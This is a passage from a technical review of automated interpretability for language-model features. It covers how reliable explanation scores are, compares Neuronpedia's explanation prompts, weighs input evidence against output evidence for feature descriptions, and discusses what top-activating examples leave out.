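Fuzzing does poorly in every row, possibly because of how this study set it up. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 (chance is 0.5), so there was little difference between features to measure. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores were much higher.

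The rankings also changed from one draw to another. On Pythia, the ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw and the ten best on another had about as few features in common as two lists picked at random from the 239, which would share 0.4 on average. Even for detection, the two top-ten lists shared fewer than one feature on average. But when only the wording of the explanation changed, about seven of the top ten for simulation stayed the same on Pythia and nine on Apertus.

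### Where the instability comes from

Drawing different excerpts hardly changed the explanations. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced exactly the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 each time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring. Checking that two explanations are similar therefore can't replace repeating the test.

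The average simulation scores suggest that something else was going on too:

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The five averages differ widely, and they rise and fall together in two models that have no features in common. If every feature got its own random excerpts, chance differences should average out over 239 features, leaving the five averages nearly equal. Something shared by all the features in a draw must therefore have affected the scores. The same random seed may have put the test texts in the same order for every feature.

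The intraclass correlation used for draws counts such a shared shift as instability, so the near-zero values for simulation partly reflect it. But the features' rankings also changed, which a shift that affected all features equally couldn't cause.

The simulation test may also have been noisier than OpenAI's. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as predicting activations token by token, but the prompt they print calls for one number per text. If their code follows the prompt, each correlation was computed from very few numbers. For both reasons, OpenAI's own scores may not be as unstable.

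The draw experiment is most relevant to methods that sample from a larger pool of strong excerpts, as Puri and colleagues do. Methods that use a strict top ten, such as OpenAI's, get the same excerpts every time from the same corpus, so the corpus row of the table is more relevant to them. Its values are low too.

### Comparing types of autoencoder

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three types of sparse autoencoder for each model and found that the differences between types were no larger than those caused by the test setup. In the main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The appendix gives 50% and 2%. Its shares for corpus, draw, explainer, wording and type add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between individual features. These shares are therefore best read as shares of the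 variance that the five choices cause.

The ranking of the autoencoder types also depended on the model. On Pythia, the standard autoencoder had an average simulation score of 0.76, and the Matryoshka type, which learns features at several levels of detail, had 0.60. On Apertus, the Matryoshka type scored slightly higher, with 0.68 against 0.64 for the standard type. An advantage found by comparing two types on one corpus with one draw could easily be an accident of the setup.

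Averages over many features are mostly steadier than the scores of individual features, so which features look easy to explain can change a lot while the average stays stable. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, and between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora. The exceptions are simulation and purity scores across draws. Average purity on Pythia, for example, ranged from 0.30 to 0.62.

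Explanations and scores can differ between corpora without being wrong. One Pythia feature was explained as "Specific bacterial species, often in the context of infection" using the Pile, and as computer viruses using GitHub code. Both may be correct, since the feature could respond to infection in general. Scores should also differ between code and Wikipedia for a feature that responds to a pattern found mainly in code. However, the ten best features for simulation on the Pile and on C4 overlapped no more than chance would predict. Specialisation is a less convincing explanation here, because both corpora contain general web text.

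Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a test on several draws before relying on it. Averaging the results helps if the scores contain some stable signal. By a standard formula, the average of $k$ runs has a reliability of

$$\frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

where ICC is the intraclass correlation of a single run. For detection on Pythia, five draws would raise it from 0.18 to 0.52. For simulation, with an intraclass correlation of about zero, averaging would not help.

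### Repeatable and correct are different things

The study didn't vary the judge or the layer, but *C2R* (2026) offers some evidence about the judge. It scored several kinds of autoencoder with a test similar to detection, using first GPT-5-mini and then GPT-5 as the judge. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, so the choice between these two judges made fairly little difference.

All of this concerns reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. A reliable test may still not be valid, meaning that it may not measure how well an explanation describes the feature. Chen's ninth-token rule, for example, would give the same answers every time without measuring the explanation.

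Detection scores may reflect something real about features. When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point, only some features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports noticeably higher detection scores for the features that do. But those features might be easier to describe, so the higher scores don't establish that their explanations are correct.

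## Which method describes a feature better?

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of *oai_token-act-pair* and *np_max-act-logits*. But Neuronpedia stores labels from both methods for some of the same features, and two larger studies test similar methods.

### The same feature under both methods

Lin chose three transcoder features of Gemma 2 2B to illustrate the new method. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both labels for each:

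| Feature | Label from the pair list | Label from *np_max-act-logits* | Some of the top logits | Share of tokens it fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, number 5943 | "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code" | "cities" | Nairobi, London, Dublin | 3.2% |
| Layer 20, number 14110 | "bracketed citation numbers within texts" | "say number 8" | Efq, RenderAtEndOf, itſelf | 4.6% |
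| Layer 21, number 11060 | 23 words about two 1970s television shows and their sound effects | "sounds" | sounds, noises, loud | 4.8% |

For the first feature, the top logits supplied the answer. Neuronpedia lists ten of them, and all are names of cities.

For the second feature, the "8" came from the list of following tokens, since the top logits are mostly old spellings and programming terms. The pair list contained the same 8s, each on the line below a peak, but the explainer missed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable model, missed them too, and its label on Neuronpedia is also about citation numbers.

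The third feature's top logits are all words about sound, but an explainer could find the theme without them. GPT-4o mini, using the pair list, wrote a label on Neuronpedia that begins "references to sound or auditory experiences". Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have described the subject of the excerpts instead. Using a different explainer fixed most of the problem here, with no change of method.

All three features fire over a hundred times as often as the "sampling" feature, which fires on 0.031% of tokens. The "cities" feature fires about 100,000 times in Neuronpedia's corpus of 3.1 million tokens, and city names are unlikely to account for that many activations. The "8" feature fires on one token in 22, and "8" is unlikely to come next that often. The new labels probably describe what activates these features most strongly, or what the features promote, and not everything that activates them.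 "A mix of location names, political words, and parts of code" isn't a helpful label, but it may describe the inputs more accurately.

Lin picked these cases to show the new method's advantages, and counterexamples are easy to find. For a feature in layer 22, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the pair list to write "references to music, music culture, storms, and instrumentation". With *np_max-act-logits*, Neuronpedia got "random diverse topics" from the same explainer. The newer label is useless, while the older one may describe a polysemantic feature fairly well.

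Explainers can also disagree when they use the same method. For a feature in layer 20, Neuronpedia has two labels from *np_max-act-logits*. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "numbers 2 and 3", which seems to describe the model's input. GPT-5 mini wrote 'say "number"', which describes the model's output, and added a note on how it had reached that answer.

### Pair lists and highlighted excerpts

Boggust and colleagues compared their pattern language with Neuronpedia's implementations of two older methods. One is *oai_token-act-pair*. The other, which they call "max-acts", is Neuronpedia's version of Paulo and colleagues' method. It gives the explainer 20 excerpts as running text, with double angle brackets around tokens whose activation is above 60% of the feature's maximum. Max-acts is a different method from *np_max-act-logits*, and neither of the older methods shows the explainer any logits.

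GPT-4o mini was both explainer and judge for 100 features per layer, from one autoencoder collection for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. Each cell gives the average scores for the pair list, the highlighted excerpts and the pattern language, in that order:

| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features per layer | Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 / 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.45 / 0.47 |
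| Detection | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 / 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 / 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.71 / 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.75 / 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.28 |

The highlighted excerpts beat the pair list in all 18 comparisons, especially on clarity. They also did better on faithfulness, which tests the output claim, although neither explainer had evidence about outputs. A better description of the input presumably helps when a feature both responds to a topic and promotes it.

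These results don't show that the highlighting itself is better. With highlighting, the explainer also got four times as many excerpts, each half as long, and wrote much longer descriptions, with a median of 139 characters compared with 55 for the pair list.

A stronger model narrows the gap between the methods. When Boggust and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as both explainer and judge on 520 GPT-2 features, the advantage of the highlighted excerpts fell from 0.26 to 0.14 on clarity, from 0.07 to 0.03 on detection and from 0.08 to 0.02 on purity. The highlighted excerpts stayed ahead but lost about half or more of their advantage on every measure, although Boggust and colleagues conclude that the choice of model doesn't affect the methods' relative performance. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues saw a similar effect of model strength in 2023, when simpler layouts helped GPT-3.5 but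 not GPT-4.

The same study has evidence relevant to short labels like "cities". Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature, and one near miss that wouldn't. For 9 of the features, people did at least as well with the pattern language (median description length 41 characters) as with the longer sentences from highlighted excerpts.

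Extra detail sometimes misled participants. One feature responds to "expected to", and its long description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. A participant therefore offered a sentence about the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly.

But a description can also be too short. One feature responds to days of the week within full sentences. Many participants given the pattern "days of the week" wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The longer description mentioned specific events, so people who read it wrote longer phrases and got stronger activations. The descriptions "sounds" and "cities" could mislead readers in the same way.

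### Testing output evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from three sources, varying the evidence that the explainer gets. They argue that asking when a feature activates covers only half the problem, and *A Weight-Based OOC Explanation of SAE Features* (2026) repeats this criticism.

The first source of descriptions is top examples. The paper took most of these descriptions from Neuronpedia, which had used the pair list, and from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. When the paper regenerated descriptions for 1,080 features, the scores were about the same.

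The second method is vocabulary projection, which Neuronpedia uses to compute its top logits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues normalise the feature's direction and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. They then show the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

The third source is amplification. The subject model processes 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature's activation held at a high value. The explainer gets the 20 tokens whose logits rose most on average and the 20 whose logits fell most. Unlike vocabulary projection, amplification includes effects that pass through later layers.

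They also combined the sources, either by putting the raw evidence into one prompt or by joining the finished descriptions end to end. The explainer model was GPT-4o mini.

Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's highest activation in each sentence was, on average, greater for the first five than for the other five.

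In the output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature's activation fixed at each of four values, two positive and two negative. GPT-4o mini gets the 12 resulting texts and 12 from each of two random features, and has to pick the set that matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers kept the changes to the activation moderate because stronger amplification could produce text like "purchase purchase purchase".

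The tests covered 12,160 units from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-2 small. Each cell shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. Most margins of error are between 2 and 3 points.

| Evidence | Gemma, residual-stream features | Gemma, MLP features | Llama, residual-stream features | Llama Instruct, neurons |
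|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Top examples, best of several descriptions | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Amplification | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Top examples and projection, one prompt | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
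| Top examples and amplification, one prompt | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
| Projection and amplification, one prompt | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| All three, one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, joined descriptions | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The "best of several" row is Transluce's own procedure, which writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score. The appendix covers three more groups of features:

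| Evidence | Llama, MLP features | GPT-2, residual-stream features | GPT-2, MLP features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Amplification | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| Top examples and projection, one prompt | 62.1 / 45.8 | 59.6 / 47.2 | 51.2 / 38.1 |
| Top examples and amplification, one prompt | 65.8 / 48.9 | 58.8 / 47.2 | 51.1 / 40.3 |
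| Projection and amplification, one prompt | 22.6 / 50.7 | 29.2 / 44.2 | 7.1 / 40.9 |
| All three, one prompt | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| All three, joined descriptions | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

On the input test, top examples beat both kinds of output evidence in all seven groups, by margins of 6.5 to 36.2 points.

Results on the output test are more mixed than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest when they write that the output methods win across all models and feature types. Amplification clearly beat top examples for both groups of Gemma features and for the Llama neurons, but the two methods were roughly level for the residual-stream features of Llama and GPT-2. Vocabulary projection scored nearly 8 points below top examples on Llama's residual-stream features.

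Descriptions of MLP features did badly on this test regardless of the evidence used to write them. When the descriptions were based only on top examples, the judge succeeded 35.1% of the time for Gemma and 34.0% for GPT-2, both within the margin of error of guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their features harder to steer with.

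Combining the evidence usually helped on both tests. Putting all three sources in one prompt worked better than using top examples alone in every group on the input test and in six of the seven on the output test. Joined descriptions often scored best on outputs but lost much of the gain on inputs. For the Llama neurons, Transluce's procedure had the best input score, which makes sense because it selects descriptions by how well they predict activations.

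### How much the input test can show

The input test is easy to pass. Most features are inactive on unrelated text, so the feature's average activation on the five neutral sentences will usually be zero. A description then passes if even one token in the other five sentences activates the feature. For the invented "New York" feature, the description "American cities" would pass if one of those other five sentences mentioned New York.

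Neurons' activations are rarely exactly zero. A useless description of a neuron might therefore pass about half the time, which would help explain the neurons' high input scores. Comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing columns.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the one-prompt combinations may have succeeded because longer descriptions give the sentence writer more ideas to try. But length can't be the whole explanation. A joined description contains the whole top-example description plus two others, yet for Gemma's MLP features it passed 31.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the top-example description alone. The writer may have used some of its five sentences for the parts about output.

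Human ratings showed the same overall pattern. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. Between the two methods, they preferred top examples for describing what activates a feature and vocabulary projection for describing its effect on the output. They rated the combination of the two best on both. Projection's lead on output was smaller than in the automated test, possibly because people find it hard to spot subtle changes across a dozen texts.

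### When input and output descriptions differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma features side by side, one from top examples and one from vocabulary projection. They used only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the differences should not come mainly from bad descriptions.

| Relation | Share | From top examples | From vocabulary projection |
|---|---|---|---|
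| Similar | 41% | genres of storytelling | genres of storytelling |
| Composition | 23% | political events and milestones | days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | bird species and wildlife | birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | notable places, organisations and events | self-reflection and purpose |

In a composition, the two descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and make more sense together. The blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives more detail on the example in the table. The feature fires on words such as "Election", "Inauguration", "funeral" and "opening", and it promotes "week", "day" and "year". It seems to help the model write "election year" or "inauguration day". Neuronpedia's list of following tokens would probably contain those time words, so *np_max-act-logits*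 should do well on this kind of feature.

In an abstraction, the promoted tokens suggest a broader concept than the top examples do. The promoted tokens broadened or completed the description from the top examples for 46% of these features and confirmed it for another 41%. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation, so a short label would have to leave one out.

### Early layers and features that never fire

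Vocabulary projection does worst on the output test in early layers and improves gradually with depth, which agrees with the findings of *Query Lens*.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens the model generates. Input features tend to be in earlier layers and output features in later ones, so output evidence is less reliable and less necessary for explaining features in early layers.

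At any depth, output evidence has the advantage of being available even for features that never fire in the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features of Gemma 2 2B and used their output tokens to write prompts that might activate them. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences written by Gemini and 1,450 random combinations of its tokens. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features with at least one prompt.

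For one of these features, in layer 23, vocabulary projection suggested computer games. A phrase about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and amplifying it made the model write about games. In 73% of the successes, however, the prompt was less natural: a single token after the marker that opens a text. Activating a feature this way shows that it can fire, but not that it does anything in ordinary text.

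Vocabulary projection also takes less computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that running it on all the neurons of Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times less than finding their top examples in a corpus the size of Neuronpedia's. Their estimate for amplification is even lower, but it looks too low. Going by their own figure for computation per token, it would cover only about eight runs of the 32 prompts, and every neuron needs its own run.

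### Evidence, layout and length

*np_max-act-logits* differs from *oai_token-act-pair* in evidence, layout, excerpt length and answer length. If its labels are better, any of these differences could be the reason.

For example, it is hard to tell why the explainer produced the label "sounds." The cause could have been the top logits or the request for a short answer, which leaves no room for the names of two television shows.

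Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide the closest published evidence on the logits alone by combining top examples with vocabulary projection. Their prompt keeps the column of token-activation pairs and adds a list of output tokens. This raised input scores in all seven groups, by 1 to 15 points. Output scores rose by 3 to 4 points in five groups and fell by 3 to 4 points in the other two. Tokens found by amplifying the feature improved output scores for Gemma's features much more, by 11 to 13 points, so Neuronpedia might get better "say" labels by using those tokens instead of the top logits.

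Even this comparison changes the length of the description, because the combined prompt calls for one or two sentences covering both input and output. The study also included no transcoder features, which Neuronpedia designed its method for.

Neuronpedia already has most of the prompts needed for a cleaner test:

| Variant | Layout | Top logits | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *oai_token-act-pair* | pairs | no | no |
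| *np_token-act-pair-logits* | pairs | yes | yes |
| *np_max-act* | peak tokens and excerpts | no | yes |
| *np_max-act-logits* | four lists | yes | yes |

Comparing *np_max-act* with *np_max-act-logits* would measure the combined value of the logits and the following tokens, since both methods use similar excerpts and give equally short answers. Comparing *np_token-act-pair-logits* with *np_max-act-logits* would mostly measure the effect of the layout.

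To measure the effect of short answers, researchers would need one more prompt that lists token-activation pairs without logits and asks for a brief answer. Comparing it with *oai_token-act-pair* would show the effect of brevity alone, and comparing it with *np_token-act-pair-logits* would show the effect of the logits. To separate the effect of the following tokens from that of the logits, researchers would also need a version of *np_max-act-logits* without the following-token list.

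The comparison should use the same features, excerpts and explainer for every prompt, and score the descriptions with both an input test and an output test. Because scores can change a lot with the choice of test texts, it should also repeat the tests on several samples of texts.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and the labels already on Neuronpedia can't replace it. The recent labels for *np_max-act* mostly describe Llama features and come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while those for *np_max-act-logits* mostly describe Gemma 2 features and come from several other explainers. One layer-21 feature on Neuronpedia does have labels from three of the variants:

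| Variant | Explainer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| *oai_token-act-pair* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "proper nouns that are names of cities, towns, states and schools" |
| *np_token-act-pair-logits* | GPT-4o mini | "proper nouns and location names" |
| *np_max-act-logits* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "places and organizations" |

The labels largely agree, probably because the excerpts made the pattern obvious. The positive logits have no clear theme. The token the feature lowers most is "town", which none of the three prompts would have shown the explainer.

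### Choosing a method

For early layers, the evidence favours top examples, shown as highlighted excerpts or, with a capable explainer, as a pair list. People who need short labels can use *np_max-act*. In late layers, the output tokens are more likely to share a theme, and *np_max-act-logits* is a reasonable choice for labels in an attribution graph.

The better method also depends on whether a feature is tied to particular tokens. Neuronpedia's lists make the pattern easy to see when a feature always peaks on or just before the same word. If the feature responds to a whole quotation or to something many tokens earlier, the explainer needs longer excerpts that show every active token. This recommendation is based on how the prompts work, because neither study reports separate scores for the two kinds of feature.

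Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results support giving the explainer top examples and output tokens in one prompt when the goal is to find texts on a topic. For steering, the output tokens matter more, especially those found by amplifying the feature. On Gemma's residual-stream features, the joined descriptions passed the output test 66.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for descriptions from top examples alone.

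A good input score is a poor reason to choose a feature for steering. Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input scores and their intervention score, so features with good input descriptions tended to do worse when tested on output. Amplifying a feature at a few strengths and reading what the model writes is a better test.

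## What do the strongest examples leave out?

A unit's ten strongest examples are a tiny and unusual sample of the texts that activate it. They leave out weaker activations, they may show only one of several meanings, and they can't include a text that isn't in the corpus.

### Weaker activations

Suppose an invented feature fires on 10,000 excerpts:

| Subject | Excerpts | Typical peak activation | Share of all activation |
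|---|---|---|---|
| hurricanes | 200 | 8 | 9.5% |
| other bad weather | 1,800 | 4 | 42.9% |
| other disruptions, such as strikes and power cuts | 8,000 | 1 | 47.6% |

The top ten examples are all about hurricanes, and removing duplicates doesn't change that. An explainer would probably label the feature "hurricanes", which fits every example it was given but only 2% of the excerpts on which the feature fires. Stronger activations add proportionally more to the residual stream, but hurricane excerpts still account for less than a tenth of what this feature adds.

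The best evidence that real units can behave like this comes from image models. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. (The loss is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.) They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated how much of its total impact came from the top of the list:

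$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I(x_{(i)})|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th highest activation, $I$ is the neuron's impact on that image, and $\beta$ is the fraction of images included. If all images mattered equally, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. These are the averages over all the neurons:

| Strongest images included | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's impact |
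|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the 15 strongest images matters about nine times as much as an average image, but 15 are too few to account for much of what the neuron does. MILAN, the 2022 system for describing vision neurons, also uses 15 images.

A neuron may also respond to different subjects at weaker activations. Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal intervals and looked at the kinds of image in each. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. The older methods they tested described only the snow. Neuron 140 is more uniform, responding to different kinds of bird at different levels.

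The percentages in the table probably don't apply to sparse features. A feature that is exactly zero on most texts has no effect on them, so its top ten texts should make up a larger share of its total impact. Those ten could still be a small share if the feature fires on thousands of texts.

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. Neuron 136 might become "3 × snow + 1 × dog" (the weights are invented), and its predicted activation on an image $x$ would be

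$$s(x) = 3\,P(\text{snow} \mid x) + 1\,P(\text{dog} \mid x)$$

where a model trained on images and captions estimates the two probabilities. The researchers fit the weights on images from the whole activation range. For neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, predictions from these explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on held-out images. The best older method reached 0.19 and MILAN 0.09. Some of the gain may come from naming several concepts instead of one, so it doesn't measure the value of weaker activations alone.

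### Judging an explanation by the top examples

People who compare "hurricanes" with the feature's ten strongest examples will give it a perfect rating. Many studies of vision neurons have used this kind of test. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it measures only recall. Because it measures recall only on the strongest inputs, it can't show that "hurricanes" misses 98% of the excerpts.

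The same test can't detect an explanation that is too broad. "Weather" and even "news" would fit all ten hurricane excerpts, although most texts about weather or news might not activate the feature.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all inputs. This takes far more human work. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that having three people check every image for one explanation would cost about $600.

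Human error is also a problem because most concepts are rare. The paid raters in their trial were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain a lizard. A rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of the 100 and wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of the marked images would contain a lizard.

The researchers reduce the cost by choosing images that are likely to affect the correlation most. An inexpensive model first guesses which images contain the concept, and a program then favours images where both the guess and the neuron's activation are far from average. If the program picks an image 20 times as often as uniform sampling would, that image counts for a twentieth as much in the estimate, so that oversampling doesn't bias the result. To deal with the errors, they combine several people's answers using Bayes' rule, which takes into account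 how rare the concept is and how often people are wrong. In the 2025 version, they put the total saving at about 150-fold.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this test to compare explanation methods on two vision models. Linear explanations did best, although their average correlation was only about 0.2. Two recent methods that use large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did not beat simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the two methods' focus on highly activating inputs, which makes the explanations too specific. Two of the researchers had developed linear explanations, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

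### Sampling across activation levels

The obvious remedy is to give the explainer some weaker examples. Paulo and colleagues tried this on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. They chose the examples in three ways: only the strongest, a random sample of all activating excerpts, or a stratified sample, which has the same number from each level of activation. These are the median scores:

| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
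|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The embedding score uses a small model to turn the explanation and each excerpt into vectors. The score is high if the activating excerpts are closer to the explanation than the non-activating ones are.

Explanations written from random and stratified samples scored slightly higher on fuzzing and detection, while those written from the strongest examples scored highest on embedding. These differences are small compared with the variation between features, since the middle half of the features' scores spans about 0.2 for each method. The test also favoured the broader samples, because it drew equally from all ten levels of activation.

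The averages hide a trade-off. Explanations based on the strongest examples were better than those based on broader samples at rejecting excerpts that don't activate the feature, but worse at recognising excerpts that activate it weakly. Both kinds did worse on weak activations than on strong ones, but the drop was smaller with the broader samples.

For individual features, the choice of examples can matter a lot. Given only the strongest examples of a layer-8 feature, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A sample from the whole activation range also contained "buff" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. The broader explanation based on that sample raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The extra examples suggest that the feature responds at least partly to the letters "buff", which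 the strongest examples alone would not show.

A layer-32 feature had the opposite result. The explainer wrote a description of food and leftovers when given the feature's strongest examples, and it scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When given a sample from the whole range of activations, the explainer wrote a vague sentence about words near prepositions and articles. That sentence scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing.

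Mixing the strongest examples with weaker ones might avoid both failures. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) give the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, at most 30 in total.

For the invented hurricane feature, the strongest quarter has 2,500 excerpts: all 200 about hurricanes, all 1,800 about other bad weather and 500 about other disruptions. Five chosen at random from this quarter would include about four on other bad weather, and the 15 from the weaker quarters would all be about other disruptions. With the ten strongest added, the explainer would get roughly 10 excerpts on hurricanes, 4 on other bad weather and 16 on other disruptions. It could then write "disruptive events, especially storms".

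Delisle and Tan study how a few unusually large activations distort the evaluation of sparse autoencoders, so they did not compare this mixture with the strongest examples alone. Their results do show that a mixed sample doesn't guarantee a precise explanation. They scored random features from eight models by the probability that a judge ranks an activating excerpt above an inactive one, where guessing gives 0.5. The averages for ordinary autoencoders ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 when the inactive excerpts were random, but only from 0.64 to 0.71 when those excerpts activated a similar feature.

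Their excerpts also end at the activating token, so the explainer can't see what comes next.

### Are weak activations noise?

The main argument for ignoring weak activations is that they may not mean anything. Under superposition, a text with one property will slightly activate units that mainly represent other properties. The hurricane feature's weak activations on strikes might be this kind of interference, in which case an explanation that covered them would describe a side effect of how the model stores information.

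Neurons are probably more exposed to this problem than features, because they can have small activations on almost any text.

Paulo and colleagues provide indirect evidence from neurons they made sparser by counting only the most active ones on each token. In Gemma 2 9B, counting the top 32 instead of the top 256 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.59 to 0.62 and the median detection score from 0.57 to 0.59. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stricter limit raised fuzzing from 0.54 to 0.55 and left detection at 0.53. Leaving out weaker activations made neurons slightly easier to describe, but most remained hard to describe.

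OpenAI's 2023 work also found that highly activating excerpts led to better explanations than random ones. This is limited evidence about weak activations, because random excerpts often don't activate a unit at all. The usual top-and-random scoring also gives extra weight to strong excerpts. Scoring explanations on a stratified sample of activating excerpts is a fairer test.

People have trouble with weaker activations too. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study of vision models in which people could often understand a neuron's very highest activations, but quickly found this harder as weaker ones were included.

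Their table can't rule out noise because it adds up the absolute size of each change, so an activation that makes a prediction worse counts as much as one that improves it. The results show that weaker activations affect the output, but part of that effect could be interference.

Even a clear pattern could be interference. If the network's direction for dogs overlaps slightly with neuron 136, every picture of a dog will activate the neuron a little. Setting the neuron to zero only on pictures of dogs would test this. If the classifier gets worse at recognising them, the weak activations are useful to it. If it stays the same or improves, "snow" may better describe what the neuron contributes to the classifier, although "snow and dogs" still better describes when it fires.

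### Several meanings

A neuron's second meaning can be common and still be missing from its top examples. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 7 and 9 on 500 excerpts about contract law, and between 4 and 6 on 5,000 recipes. The highest-ranked recipe is 501st, so giving an explainer the top fifty examples instead of the top ten adds no recipes. Sampling at random from the top 1,000, as Puri and colleagues do, would make about half of the examples recipes.

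The explainer still has to recognise that the examples form two groups. If its instructions require one short description, it may describe only the clearer group or write something vague enough to cover both, such as "formal instructions".

NeuronScope, by Liu and colleagues, writes a separate explanation for each meaning, in four steps:

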